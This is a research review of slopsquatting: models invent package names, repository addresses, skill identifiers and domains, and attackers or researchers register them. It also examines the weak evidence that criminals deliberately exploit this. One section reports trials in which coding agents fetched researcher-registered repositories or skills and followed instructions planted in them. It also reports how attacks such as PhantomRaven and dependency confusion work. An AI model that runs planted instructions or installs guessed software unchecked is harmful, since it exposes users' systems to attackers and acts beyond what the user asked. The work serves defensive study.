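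To test for this kind of repetition, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 Python prompts that had already led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times on four of the models in their study. The same name came back more than once in 58% of cases, including 43% in which it came back all ten times. In 39% it never came back. Most invented names therefore came back either nearly every time or not at all, and a few reruns are usually enough to tell which.

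Their other experiments help explain why models repeat some invented names. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely continuation. Raising it led to more invented names, but restricting the models to their most likely continuations did not reduce the rate. For some prompts, then, the invented name is the most likely answer, and the model will keep giving it.

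The 43% overstates how often an attacker could predict which invented name a given user will see. The researchers reran only prompts that had already produced an invented name, and they repeated them word for word, whereas an attacker doesn't know how a user will phrase a question. In the main experiment, they had asked for package names at a temperature of 0.01, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. If they kept that setting for the reruns, it would account for some of the repetition.

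Churilov asked each model each question only once, so his study has no equivalent test for the 2026 models. But a few names recurred often in his results. The 104 names that all five models invented are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names, yet they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. They average 26 mentions each, about five per model, while the remaining names average fewer than two. Since every prompt was different, many of the shared names probably came up in answer to several different questions, which is closer to what an attacker needs than a name that recurs only when the same prompt is repeated.

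This is compatible with the finding of Spracklen and colleagues that 81% of distinct invented names came from only one of their 16 models, because most distinct names are rare while a small shared group comes up often. Churilov also compared the models in pairs. On average, both models in a pair had invented 22% of the names that either had invented. For DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 34%, or 344 of 1,005 names.

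An attacker who registers a shared name can reach users of several companies' assistants at once. The security company Socket points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Hallucinations Create “Slopsquatting” Supply Chain Threat* that attackers can find such names by questioning the models directly, without access to anyone's chats. Churilov estimates that his model queries cost about $1,160. An attacker could also automate the choice of questions. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) describes a testing tool called HFuzzer, which generates varied coding tasks and found more distinct invented names than an earlier tool.

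Attackers can't register some of the shared names. Four of the 16 on npm begin with `@ember/`, a prefix that belongs to the organization behind the Ember web framework, and PyPI also prohibits certain names. Predictable names don't necessarily attract registrants either. Churilov found that people had registered only about 1% of the invented names within roughly six months.

The most predictable names are also the ones for which it is hardest to show that a model was the cause. Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one edit away from a registered package, so a programmer or an ordinary typosquatter could easily come up with one without a model.

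### Why different models invent the same names

Churilov proposes two explanations. The first is that companies train their models on the same public pages, including tutorials and forum posts that often call a package by an informal name or by the name of its module, so the models learn the same wrong name. The second is that models extend a naming convention too far. Ember's documentation refers to modules with names such as `@ember/service`, which look like npm packages, but Ember distributes them only as parts of its main package. A model that has learned the convention may tell users to install the module separately.

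Shared text probably can't explain most of the invented names. Spracklen and colleagues were surprised that models from the same family, which presumably had the same training data, mostly invented different names. The two Anthropic models Churilov tested shared just under 18% of their invented names, less than almost any other pair. Shared text better explains the small group of names that all the models invent, though Churilov cannot tell whether two models learned a name from the same pages or produced it by following similar patterns.

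Neither explanation covers a name that only one model produces. Spracklen told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that such a name can arise because a model writes names piece by piece and the number of real packages is finite. The model can reach a point where no possible next piece leads to a real name, and it then completes the name anyway.

A model may be able to recognize an invented name after producing it. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the models were right more than 75% of the time. This fits Kalai and colleagues' result that a model generates errors more often than it misclassifies them.

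### How far the rates apply to other prompts and models

The prompts may have made the 2026 models look better than they are. Spracklen and colleagues released them in January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, and Churilov did not write new ones to check. In his results, prompts written by a language model led to invented names more often (4.8–5.4% of mentions) than the Stack Overflow questions did (2.3–3.1%).

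Mentioning a nonexistent package in the prompt has a much larger effect. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 impossible requests, many of them involving nonexistent packages. They counted a response as a hallucination if the model wrote the code anyway. The models caught 86% of misspelled package names but went along with 94% of names that were correctly spelled but fictional. Describing the task as routine work instead of asking a question raised the overall hallucination rate by 21 percentage points.

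The largest model in this study, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote code for all 22 of the nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages it was given. In Churilov's test, only 4.80% of the package names from DeepSeek V3.2 were invented. (DeepSeek's service may have switched to another model during his test, so the models in the two studies may not match exactly.) The results differ so much because Churilov measured how often a model comes up with a false name, while Dasu and colleagues measured how often it accepts one from the user. Both matter if an invented name spreads, because a user who gets the name from one assistant and asks another how to use it will probably receive instructions instead of a warning.

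Larger models still often hallucinate about packages and features that don't exist. Dasu and colleagues found that the rate fell from 88% among models with up to 7 billion parameters to 61% among those with at least 80 billion. The rate for mathematically impossible tasks fell much more, from 84% to 32%. Reasoning alone can't establish whether someone has published a package, and the researchers suggest that larger models get better at recognizing what is impossible but not what merely doesn't exist.

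Two of the five models Churilov calls frontier models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, are smaller, cheaper versions, and he ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. His rates may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026, or for much weaker ones. Root.cz reports that an earlier study, *Importing Phantoms* by Krishna and colleagues (2025), found rates from 0.22% to 46% depending on the model.

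Churilov also left out coding agents that can search the web, which may behave very differently. The closest evidence concerns invented addresses for code repositories, not invented package names. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), the coding agent Cursor CLI reached the correct repository 93.4% of the time when it searched first, and used an invented address 99.1% of the time when it didn't. Whether it searched depended on the underlying model and the wording of the request. When told directly to download a repository, it searched in at least 94% of runs with the Gemini and GPT models, but in none with Claude Sonnet.

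## Trials in which researchers registered the invented names

Laboratory tests count how often models invent package names, but they don't involve anyone who wants the software. A few security researchers registered invented names themselves to find out whether people or agents would install the packages. Each registration made part of a false claim true, since the package now existed, and let the researchers count downloads.

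### A demonstration without outsiders

In *Can you trust ChatGPT’s package recommendations?*, Lanyado (2023) put 428 programming questions to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. More than 120 of the answers included at least one package that nobody had published. When asked how to connect a JavaScript program to the database ArangoDB, ChatGPT recommended an npm package called `arangodb`, but the real package is `arangojs`.

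Lanyado's team published a harmless package under the name ChatGPT had invented. They then posed as an unsuspecting user and asked ChatGPT again, and it gave the same name. The install command now worked, and the package sent back a signal to show that it had run.

The cause of this installation is certain because the researchers asked the question and followed the answer themselves. The demonstration is therefore not evidence that anyone else would have done so.

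### `huggingface-cli`: an empty package with thousands of downloads

Lanyado's next trial involved outsiders. While testing four models for the security company Lasso, he noticed the command `pip install huggingface-cli` in their answers. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and its command-line tool came with a package called `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name `huggingface-cli`. PyPI's *HuggingFace integration*, the registry page for his upload, listed a 745-byte file and had no description.

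Three months later, Lanyado reported "more than 30k authentic downloads". Security scanners and mirror sites automatically download new packages, so he had uploaded a second dummy package to measure this traffic, under a name nobody would type by accident, `blabladsa123`. He did not publish raw counts for either package or explain how he calculated the authentic downloads. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024. Without the raw counts, readers cannot tell why the two figures differ.

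Even 15,000 downloads is probably far more than scanners would produce. Eriksen estimates that each new release on npm gets 60–100 automatic downloads, and PyPI would have to be very different for scanners to produce Lanyado's total. Many computers therefore probably requested the package on someone's behalf.

The number of people behind the downloads is much less certain. Companies often rebuild their software automatically, and each rebuild can download the same package again, so one project could account for hundreds of downloads. Comparison with the nonsense package can't correct for these repeats, because no project would include that package. It also can't correct for scanners that prioritize names resembling a well-known company's.

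### Did a model send them?

Lanyado's comparison has a larger gap, because people had a good reason to guess the wrong package name without a model's help. The command for running `huggingface_hub` was `huggingface-cli`, so someone who knew the command could easily assume that the package had the same name. Users were already discussing a bug with the command in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, in a report reproduced in Lightrun's *after install huggingface_hub with pip, the huggingface_cli command not found*.

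Models and people could independently make the same mistake of guessing the package name from the command, and either could lead to downloads. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* lists generated code, bad advice on message boards and user error as possible sources, without choosing among them. Hugging Face has since renamed the command `hf`. According to its *Hub Python Library documentation*, PyPI now has a package called `hf` that runs the tool, so a user who guesses the package name from the new command will be right.

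In a separate trial, Eriksen searched npm for commands that named unpublished packages. He registered 14 of the names in July 2025 and had registered 128 by the following January. The packages received 121,539 downloads in seven months. Downloads dipped over the Christmas holidays, which suggests that much of the traffic depended on people being at work.

The most popular name, `openapi-generator-cli`, received 48,356 downloads. It too was a natural short form of a real package's name, `@openapitools/openapi-generator-cli`. Eriksen found the 128 names in documentation and scripts and did not trace them to models, although a model may have written some of those texts. A plausible wrong name can evidently attract tens of thousands of downloads even when no chatbot is known to have recommended it. To isolate the models' influence, Lanyado would have needed to register a second, equally natural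 name that models did not recommend.

Lanyado also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that several large companies used or recommended his empty package. One was the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which included the invented install command in the README (introductory file) of a research project. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* names the project as GraphTranslator and adds that Hugging Face itself called the package in one of its projects. Hugging Face removed the call after Lanyado reported it, and GraphTranslator's README no longer mentions the package.

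Nobody has established whether a model wrote Alibaba's instructions, but readers could get the false name from them without using a chatbot. The mistake may also have lasted longer because the empty package kept the command from failing.

No attacker took part in this trial, although ITPro headlined its article *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages*. The article's opening sentence described only a "potential path" for hackers.

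### `react-codeshift`: a name that spread by copying

Eriksen traced the name `react-codeshift` to a batch of 47 machine-written skill files that appeared in a public GitHub repository (a shared project folder) on 17 October 2025. At least two of the files told agents to run `npx react-codeshift`, with file paths that imitated those of real tools. Eriksen saw no sign that a person had reviewed them.

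People then copied the files. About 100 of the copies were forks, which duplicate a whole repository, with the skill file still in its original place. One user put the file into more than 30 repositories. A few people rearranged the folders, and someone translated the text into Japanese. In another copy, somebody replaced `npx` with `bunx`, a similar command that uses the same registry, but left the invented name on the same line unchanged.

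When Eriksen registered the name in January 2026, 237 repositories contained it, though no attacker had done anything to spread it. All 237 trace back to the same batch of files, so the number measures how often people copied one hallucination, not how often models invented it. Many of the people who spread the name may never have seen it, since they could fork a repository without reading it. In the three months before the registration, the command would have failed for anyone who ran it, but people kept copying it.

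Eriksen's empty package received about 74 downloads on its first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. He attributes the first day's downloads to scanners and mirrors, because a package that nobody uses normally gets no downloads after that. He thinks the later downloads came from agents following the skill files. Durnas states this as fact in *What is Slopsquatting?*, a later article from the same company.

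The download counts don't identify who or what ran the command. It is reasonable to infer that agents did, since the instructions were written for them and Eriksen found the name nowhere else. But twelve downloads in five days could also come from a few curious people, a late scanner or a single automated job.

The trial with the clearest machine origin therefore recorded very little use, with twelve downloads in five days, or about 2 a day. By Lanyado's figures, `huggingface-cli` had more than 300 a day. The number of places that mention a name is a poor guide to how often people install it. Among Eriksen's other placeholders, `git-scripts-pre-push` appeared in 126 npm packages but had only 93 downloads, no more than scanners would produce. `mikro-orm-esm` appeared in no npm packages but had 314 downloads, apparently from people following documentation elsewhere.

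### Agents that guess where software is

Download counts don't record the step between a model's output and the installation. Aya Spira and colleagues observed this step directly in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (July 2026). They studied GitHub repositories and agent skills instead of packages.

A GitHub address combines the owner's account name with the project's name. Users often remember only the project's name, so an agent told to fetch the project has to work out the owner. The researchers asked six models with no search tool for the command to download ten projects created in 2025 and five well-known older ones, repeating each request 100 times.

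The models gave the wrong address for the newer projects 92.4% of the time, but for the older ones only 0.9%. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a newer project, the model never gave the right owner. Spira and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, because the models got a project right only if it existed before that data ended. A newer model would probably know these ten projects but would have the same trouble with projects that became popular after its training.

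A stranger could not have made most of these wrong addresses real by registering an account. Only 27% of the answers about newer projects named an account that nobody had registered. Many of the others named someone else's existing account, where only the holder could have created a project. Some contained only a placeholder such as "username".

Error rates varied widely among coding agents. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, produced a usable address in 287 of 500 runs, and 82% of those addresses were wrong. Cursor CLI was wrong 1.5–8% of the time with four of the six models tested in it, because those models usually searched the web first.

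These rates can change within months. The researchers compared two versions of Cursor CLI, both using Gemini 3 Flash, on a project that makes Apple's AirPods work with other companies' devices. The January 2026 version gave a wrong address in 65–75% of runs. The April version did so in 5.6% of runs when told to download the project, but in 90% when asked to print the download command.

For skills, the researchers used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people can operate through messaging apps, and ClawHub, the marketplace that supplies its skills. They asked OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills by name, ten times each. It chose an identifier that belonged to no existing skill in 127 of the 140 runs, and the right one in the other 13. They also asked four models to install ClawHub's second most downloaded skill. None of the 40 attempts installed the right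 skill, and 38 led to the same unregistered identifier.

These mistakes are easier to explain than an invented package. ClawHub gives each skill a display name and a separate identifier, which can be quite different, and the agent guesses one from the other, sometimes dropping a word. The researchers chose the 14 skills because their names had these features, so the 91% error rate does not apply to all of the more than 56,000 skills on ClawHub.

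### What agents did once the wrong address existed

Spira and colleagues then registered wrong names that the agents had produced. For the skills, they uploaded copies of the originals so that any outsider who arrived by mistake would still get working software. The software under the wrong name now did what the user wanted, so the agents' claims became more fully true than the models' claims had after Lanyado registered an empty package.

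The researchers also tested whether an agent would follow instructions planted in the material it had fetched. Some were instructions to run a program, and others were to misuse the agent's own tools. The table covers requests for the AirPods project, with 20 runs per row.

| Coding assistant and model | Runs that fetched the researchers' repository | Runs that also followed the planted instructions |
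|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Cursor, GPT-5.2 Codex | 7 | 4 |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini CLI 0.24.5, Gemini 2.5 | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini CLI 0.25.0, Gemini 2.5 | 10 | 7 |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | 20 | 13 |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | 7 | 7 |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 | 9 |

In total, the assistants fetched the researchers' repository in 89 of 160 runs and followed the planted instructions in 55. The instructions varied between rows, so the last column can't be used to rank the assistants.

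OpenClaw and two related assistants did worse with skills. They fetched the researchers' skill in at least 8 of 10 runs and then followed its instructions every time, except for OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 Codex, which inspected the planted program before running it and carried out the attack in only 4 of 10 runs. The researchers measured the rates of fetching the skill and following its instructions separately, then multiplied them to get overall attack success rates of 40–100%.

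In these tests the user typed only a project's name, and the agent chose the address and downloaded what it found there. Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes then read the project's instructions and acted on them without further input. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat generally did so only after the user asked another ordinary question, such as how to run the project. No coding assistant refused to act because of what the repository contained.

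The user's chance to stop a wrong download depends on the assistant's settings. Cline ran Python programs without asking, while a stricter assistant may request permission. That request helps only if the user notices that the owner is wrong, and many users never knew the right owner.

The researchers made every request themselves, so they know what caused each download, while Lanyado and Eriksen could not. But they counted no installs by outsiders, and their results are not evidence that criminals use the method. Durnas, whose company looks for malware in package registries, reports malicious packages with names that fit the pattern but can't prove why anyone chose those names.

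Spira and colleagues think their results probably understate the real exposure, because many other agents and platforms may have the same weakness. But their choice of targets tends to overstate it. The AirPods project was an especially easy case, since four of the six models gave the same wrong address in at least 76% of their answers without a search tool. Because the uploads were harmless, the trials also did not test whether GitHub or ClawHub would have detected and removed malicious ones.

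The companies that Spira and colleagues contacted mostly placed the problem outside their security programmes. GitHub replied that letting people create repositories under available names is expected behaviour, and that the risk came from models and agents. Anthropic replied that its programme excludes hallucinations and referred the researchers to a separate address for reports about model behaviour. Google filed a bug for its product team to assess. ClawHub agreed that invented identifiers are a risk, but argued that registering one is not enough for an attack because ClawHub scans uploads for malware. It was considering whether to reserve high-risk names and require assistants to look up a skill before installing it.

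## Records of who registers invented package names and web domains

Evidence about strangers who register invented names comes from registry records, malware databases and the companies that search both. It is fairly good for estimating how often strangers register these names, but poor for determining whether they got the names from a model.

### About one invented name in a hundred

In November 2026 Churilov found that people had registered 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 package names that his five models had invented in April. These included 22 of the 1,746 names invented for PyPI and 3 of the 536 invented for npm.

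He relied mainly on the registries' public details, and 22 of the 25 packages contain files he did not inspect. Of the other three, one had a malware record, and npm had replaced it with a placeholder. Another is empty, and its publisher describes it as a name reservation. The third contains no code. At least one of the 25 therefore carried malware, and as many as 23 could have.

The total of 25 may be too low. If someone registered a name on PyPI in May and deleted the package in September, the November lookup would probably have shown the name as never registered.

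The 1.1% registration rate is also hard to interpret because models produced all 2,282 names, with no comparison group. A fair comparison would use equally natural names that no model had produced. If people also registered 1% of those in six months, the models would have made no visible difference. PyPI already has about 857,000 registered names and npm about 4.2 million, and some new packages will match a model's invention by chance.

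Anyone choosing names by questioning models would probably prefer those that every model invents. But people registered 1 of the 104 names that all five models had invented (1.0%), against 24 of the other 2,178 (1.1%). This rough check gives no sign that registrants used models to choose names, though many of the 104 names may not have been available. PyPI's security team told Churilov that only 41 names on an earlier list with more than 100 Python names were open to registration under its rules.

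### A list made public by accident

On 29 April 2026 Churilov privately sent his list of shared names to PyPI's security team and to Socket. The next day he accidentally put it in his project's public repository, and an open archive stored a copy. He noticed in July and deleted the files in August, but anyone could still find them in the repository's history until 7 November. Early versions of his paper had also included 13 of the 104 names.

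The mistake gave him a natural experiment. If published lists attract registrants, people should register the published names more often than similar unpublished ones. He fixed the groups and the main test before looking up any name, so he could not pick a comparison after seeing the results. His word is the only evidence for the date of this plan, because he kept it in a private repository.

For comparison, he used the 128 unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. He matched published names with unpublished ones of similar length that the models had mentioned about equally often, and dropped names without a match. Of the remaining names, people had registered none of the 87 published ones and two of the 101 unpublished ones.

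The difference is −2.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.9 to +2.5, so the data are reasonably compatible with publication lowering the registration rate, raising it, or having no effect. An increase of 2.5 points could be large in relative terms, since a rise from 1% to 3.5% would more than triple the rate.

The groups were too small for the test to detect a moderate effect, because registrations are so rare. Churilov calculated that if people normally register 1% of such names, publication would have had to raise the rate to about 10.5% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Finding no registrations does little to show whether publication doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, because the chance that nobody registers any of 87 names is 42% at the lower rate and still 17% at the higher one.

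The 10.5% describes how sensitive the test was before the results came in, so it doesn't conflict with the interval, which rules out an increase of more than 2.5 points. The interval depends on the results, which happened to include no registrations among the published names.

Few people may have seen the list. The archive recorded 20 downloads, and one outsider made a public copy of the repository. The unavailable names also weaken the comparison, since nobody could have registered them.

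Somebody registered only one of the 13 names printed in the paper, 47 days after publication. That name was not among the 87 in the main test. Churilov found no code in the package, which would fit a reader reserving the name to protect others. If so, the immediate cause was his paper rather than a chatbot's answer, but one registration is too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

Even a much larger experiment of this kind would only test whether publishing a list of invented names leads people to register them. Attackers can query the models themselves, so the lack of a visible effect could mean either that they ignore hallucinated names or that they collect their own.

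### Names that had already hosted malware

Churilov also found that at least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware before his tests. Thirteen were on npm, which had already replaced the malicious packages with placeholders under the same names. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages had disappeared, but OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, still had records of them from before 2026.

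These 23 names are not among the 2,282. The npm names already existed when the models produced them, so by his rules they do not count as invented. He had no creation dates for the PyPI names, so he classed them as unknown. The malicious packages came before the outputs he recorded, so the 23 names are not hallucinations that came true.

It is unclear why the models suggested these names. They may have learned them from the malicious packages, or from the lists that security companies publish after finding such packages. Attackers and models may also have produced the same names independently, because the names sound like real tools. Or the attackers may have got the idea from an older model that invented the names.

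Spracklen and colleagues found that models rarely reuse the names of packages that no longer exist. This can't settle the question, because the finding covers all the invented Python names in their study, while the 23 are a small group that stands out because of its history.

A researcher could test the first explanation with a model whose training text ended before the malicious package appeared. If that model also produced the name, it could not have learned the name from the package. Churilov does not report such a test, and he keeps the names private for safety.

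He considers names like these natural targets for slopsquatting, because the models still suggest them after the registries have removed the malware. On npm, however, the registry's own placeholder is an obstacle to new attackers.

### `unused-imports`, the usual example of an attack

The npm package `unused-imports` is the usual example of a confirmed slopsquatting attack. OSV's *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)* (2025) lists version 9.9.0 as an "info stealer" that targets access tokens, which let programs log in without a password. The record does not cover why anyone chose the name.

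The claim about hallucinations came from Koi Security, which sells protection against malicious software packages. In October 2025 it described a campaign it called PhantomRaven, made up of 126 npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads. One of them was `unused-imports`. The real package, `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, is an add-on for ESLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes. Koi Security argued that an AI assistant might suggest the shorter name as a simpler alternative.

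That is plausible, but Koi Security showed no model output containing the name. It also wrote that victims had installed PhantomRaven packages on an AI's recommendation, but gave no evidence that an AI had recommended them.

The packages contained only a harmless script that printed "Hello, world!", but their lists of dependencies (other packages that npm must fetch during installation) included one on a server the operator controlled. npm downloaded the harmful code from that server and ran it automatically. Scanners that examined only the copy in the registry found nothing wrong.

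Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, identified 88 more packages from November 2025 to February 2026. They compared the hidden code with samples from the original campaign, including `unused-imports`. The code was identical except for the server's address, and they concluded that one operator was responsible for both the original and the later packages.

A week after their article appeared, in March 2026, the operator contacted them and denied any malicious intent. The operator said the code collected information to show companies that their automated build systems were vulnerable. The operator would then report the problem, possibly for a bug bounty (a payment for finding a security flaw). Months earlier, Koi Security had listed the account name `jpdhackerone11`, apparently a reference to HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes. The name fits the operator's account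 but does not prove it.

Misal and Raj softened their wording and noted that the code did not seem to have taken any actual passwords or keys, although Koi Security had reported that it was stealing them. They had good reason to be suspicious at first, because the code collected far more than a researcher would need to confirm an installation, nothing in the packages identified them as research, and the operator kept changing accounts.

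The names have simpler explanations than hallucination, whatever the operator's motive. Programmers often shorten the names of add-ons, and ESLint's older configuration files let them leave out the prefix `eslint-plugin-`. Someone who has seen `unused-imports` in such a file could easily try to install it under that name. Misal and Raj interpret some of the later names as bets that developers would leave out a prefix.

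Other names in the original campaign, such as `airbnb-scraper` and `crowdstrike`, refer to companies. These suggest *dependency confusion*, an older attack that relies on guessing the names of a company's internal packages. As Sonatype's *Inside a 176-Package npm Campaign Built to Beat Your Internal Dependencies* explains, the attacker publishes a package under the guessed name with a very high version number, so that the company's systems may choose it over the internal one. According to Sonatype's *PhantomRaven*, one package in the campaign had a version numbered 99.0.0. Dependency confusion would also fit an operator who wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in companies' build systems.

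Misal and Raj call the campaign slopsquatting, but they describe the strategy as taking unclaimed names that real projects would plausibly use, which someone could do even if language models did not exist.

Durnas, writing for Aikido, which helped to publicise the case, more cautiously calls `unused-imports` only "potentially" an intentional slopsquatting attack and admits that the company can't prove attackers' motives. The package still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, more than three months after OSV had listed it as malware. Durnas suggests that assistants may still be recommending it, existing projects may be reinstalling it, or people may be following old documentation.

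Headlines about later attacks have used "slopsquatting" even more loosely. In August 2026 an attacker published hundreds of malicious npm packages within days. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* uses the term in its title, but its text says the names may have been randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes names that combine terms such as `bigops` and `bnpl` with other words, apparently automatically.

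### Invented web addresses

Models invent web addresses as well as package names. An invented address for a real organisation is called a *phantom domain* if someone could register it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the largest study, *Phantom Squatting*, in June 2026.

The team built a system that wrote 685,339 queries about the services of 913 brands and put them to two small, inexpensive models at three temperature settings. The queries were designed to exploit known weaknesses, such as models' tendency to accept a false premise. One was a request for the administrative dashboard of a postal marketplace, which wrongly assumed that outsiders could expect to find one. The results therefore show what models can produce when queries target their weaknesses, and ordinary users may receive invented addresses much less often.

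Of the 2.1 million different URLs the models produced, 13,229 (about 0.6%) already led to malicious sites. These sites endanger users, but a model could have learned their URLs from its training text, so the number is not evidence that attackers chose the URLs by consulting models.

Another 809,455 addresses led nowhere. Unit 42 counts about 250,000 domains among these that anyone could register. But it also says that only about 87,630 of the dead addresses had an unregistered main domain, the part that a person buys. The rest were invented pages or subdomains on domains that already had owners. These figures are hard to reconcile, since each address has only one main domain and 87,630 addresses cannot contain 250,000 different unregistered ones.

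The system then monitored the domains on its list for new registrations. Unit 42 reports that attackers registered some of them 18 to 51 days after the system flagged them.

| Organisation imitated | When the attacker registered the domain | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Postal service's online marketplace | 23 days after flagging | Fake shop built with the Montana Empire phishing kit |
| National postal service | 51 days after | Fake site offering a malicious Android app |
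| Sports betting company | 45 days after | Copy of the site that collected login details |
| Competing betting company | 40 days after | Similar site by the same person |
| European retail bank | 35 days after | Domain registered again; no attack described |
| Bank in the United Arab Emirates | 11 months before | Fake site that collected company logins |

These intervals are useful to defenders, who could block a domain before an attack begins. But we can't tell from them where the attackers got the names. The attackers presumably never saw the output of Unit 42's system, so they would have had to query a model themselves to copy a name from one. The dates would look the same if they had thought of the names on their own.

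Some matches were almost bound to occur by chance. A list of 250,000 domains for 913 brands has about 270 per brand, or fewer than 100 if the smaller count is right. Several of the matching domains consist of a brand name followed by an obvious word such as "login" or "business", which criminals could think of without a chatbot. Unit 42 does not report how many of the watched domains people registered in total, or how many of those registrations were harmless, so there is no equivalent of Churilov's 1.1%. There is also no way to tell whether attackers register phantom domains more often than equally natural names that the models did not produce.

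The Emirati bank case shows that a name can match without being copied. An attacker registered the domain on 1 April 2025, and the system produced the same name 11 months later. Unit 42 treats this as confirming its theory, because models and human attackers had "independently converged" on one name. But independent convergence points to a common cause, which implies that the attacker did not need the model.

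Unit 42 also argues that the models could not have learned the malicious domains from their training text, because both models came out before anyone registered the domains. This is wrong for the Emirati bank, whose false domain is older than the model released in June 2025. The argument is sound for the domains registered in 2026, but it does not establish whether the attackers got those domains from a model.

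### The Montana Empire case

Unit 42 presents Montana Empire as its clearest example. On 8 March 2026, Unit 42's system collected 13 invented addresses on a single domain that resembled the name of a postal service's online marketplace. Both models produced the domain, and it appeared even at the lowest temperature, so other users asking similar questions might well have received it too.

On 31 March someone registered the domain and opened a fake version of the marketplace. The site collected card details and identity documents, and an operator used a control panel to pass on the victims' one-time passwords. The researchers recovered the software from the attacker's server and found a project folder left by an AI coding assistant. Its session logs showed that the attacker had used the assistant to copy pages from real shops, write the server software and build a control system that worked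 through the messaging app Telegram.

Nothing in Unit 42's account of the logs supports its conclusion that the attacker and Unit 42's own system both arrived at the domain through a language model's prediction. According to the logs, an assistant helped build the fake shop, but Unit 42 does not list choosing a domain among the assistant's tasks. A request for domain names would have been the most important finding, so its absence from the article counts somewhat against the theory. This is not conclusive, because the attacker could have asked another chatbot.

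The attacker had prepared the software for a fake postal marketplace before registering the domain, which also suggests the simpler explanation that the attacker needed an address that sounded like the real one.

The theory of phantom domains also requires that victims reach the site because a chatbot gave them its address. Unit 42 does not identify any such person or agent in its six cases, and phishing sites can also attract victims through email or advertising. Even if the attacker took the name from a model, there is no evidence that the address misled any of the model's users.

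### What would prove where an attacker got a name

The companies that publicise these attacks sell defences against them. Aikido's article recommends its tool for checking npm installations, and Unit 42's lists several Palo Alto Networks products, including one from Koi. This commercial interest is no reason to reject their records of malware and registration dates, which others can check, but their claims about attackers' motives call for caution because they are harder to check and make the products seem more necessary. The same interest makes Durnas's admission more credible, since a proven attack would have been better publicity.

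The best proof that an attacker took a name from a chatbot would be the attacker's own records, such as a chat asking for package names or a program that queried a model and registered its answers. Such records sometimes survive on an attacker's server, as the Montana Empire logs did.

A large set of names from one operator could also provide statistical evidence about whether the names came from a model. PhantomRaven would have been suitable because Koi Security published its 126 names. Researchers could have asked models available in August 2025 for packages that do the same jobs, then counted how many of the operator's names came up and how many from a comparison set of similar shortened names that the operator had not used. If the operator's names came up much more often, copying from a model would become a likely explanation. The list also includes `spaintest1`, which a model would be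 unlikely to recommend.

The evidence shows that people register about 1% of invented package names within six months and that at least one of the packages in Churilov's sample was malware. It does not show that the person who uploaded that malware, or the operator behind `unused-imports`, got the name from a model. No public case proves that criminals slopsquat deliberately, but it is likely enough to guard against, since it takes little money or effort and researchers have shown that it could work.

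The evidence is weaker for domains. Attackers have registered domains that models also invent, and a list of those invented domains can warn defenders even if the attackers never used a model. But none of Unit 42's six cases proves its stronger claim, that attackers are registering these domains to catch traffic from AI systems.

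## Tests of defences after an invented name has been registered

Checking that a package exists is the simplest defence against slopsquatting, but it stops working once somebody registers the invented name, as Lanyado did with `huggingface-cli` in December 2023.

| | Before the upload | After the upload |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI's response to a lookup | 404 (not found) | 200 (found) |
| Result of the existence check | Name rejected | Name accepted |
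| Result of `pip install huggingface-cli` | Error | Installs an empty package |
| Claim that a package of this name exists | False | True |
| Claim that it contains Hugging Face's command-line tool | False | False |

The check tests only whether the package exists, but the user needs it to contain the tool. Before anyone uploaded a package under the invented name, the chatbot was wrong about both, so checking for existence also caught the error about the contents.

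Comparing dates, as Churilov did, doesn't solve the problem for users. If an attacker registers a name in May and a model recommends it in June, the package is older than the answer, so the invented name passes as genuine. A defence that works after registration needs other evidence about the package, or a reference list from before the attack.

### Judging a package by its registry record

The defence in *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) first checks whether a package name exists on PyPI. If it does, a classifier (a program that learns from examples how to sort things into groups) estimates whether the package is suspicious. Eight of its ten features describe the name, including its length, whether it contains words like "super" or "magic", and how closely it resembles one of 15,000 popular packages. The other two come from the package's PyPI record: the number of maintainers and whether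 there is a link to GitHub.

The test used 300 Python requests, of which about 140 were ordinary tasks, 55 involved obscure libraries and 105 were meant to provoke invented package names. A small Llama model answered first, and a larger one took over if the small one failed twice. The system made 823 judgements about packages and flagged 179. PyPI had no package for 89 of the flagged names but had one for the other 90, so checking only whether a package existed would have let those 90 through.

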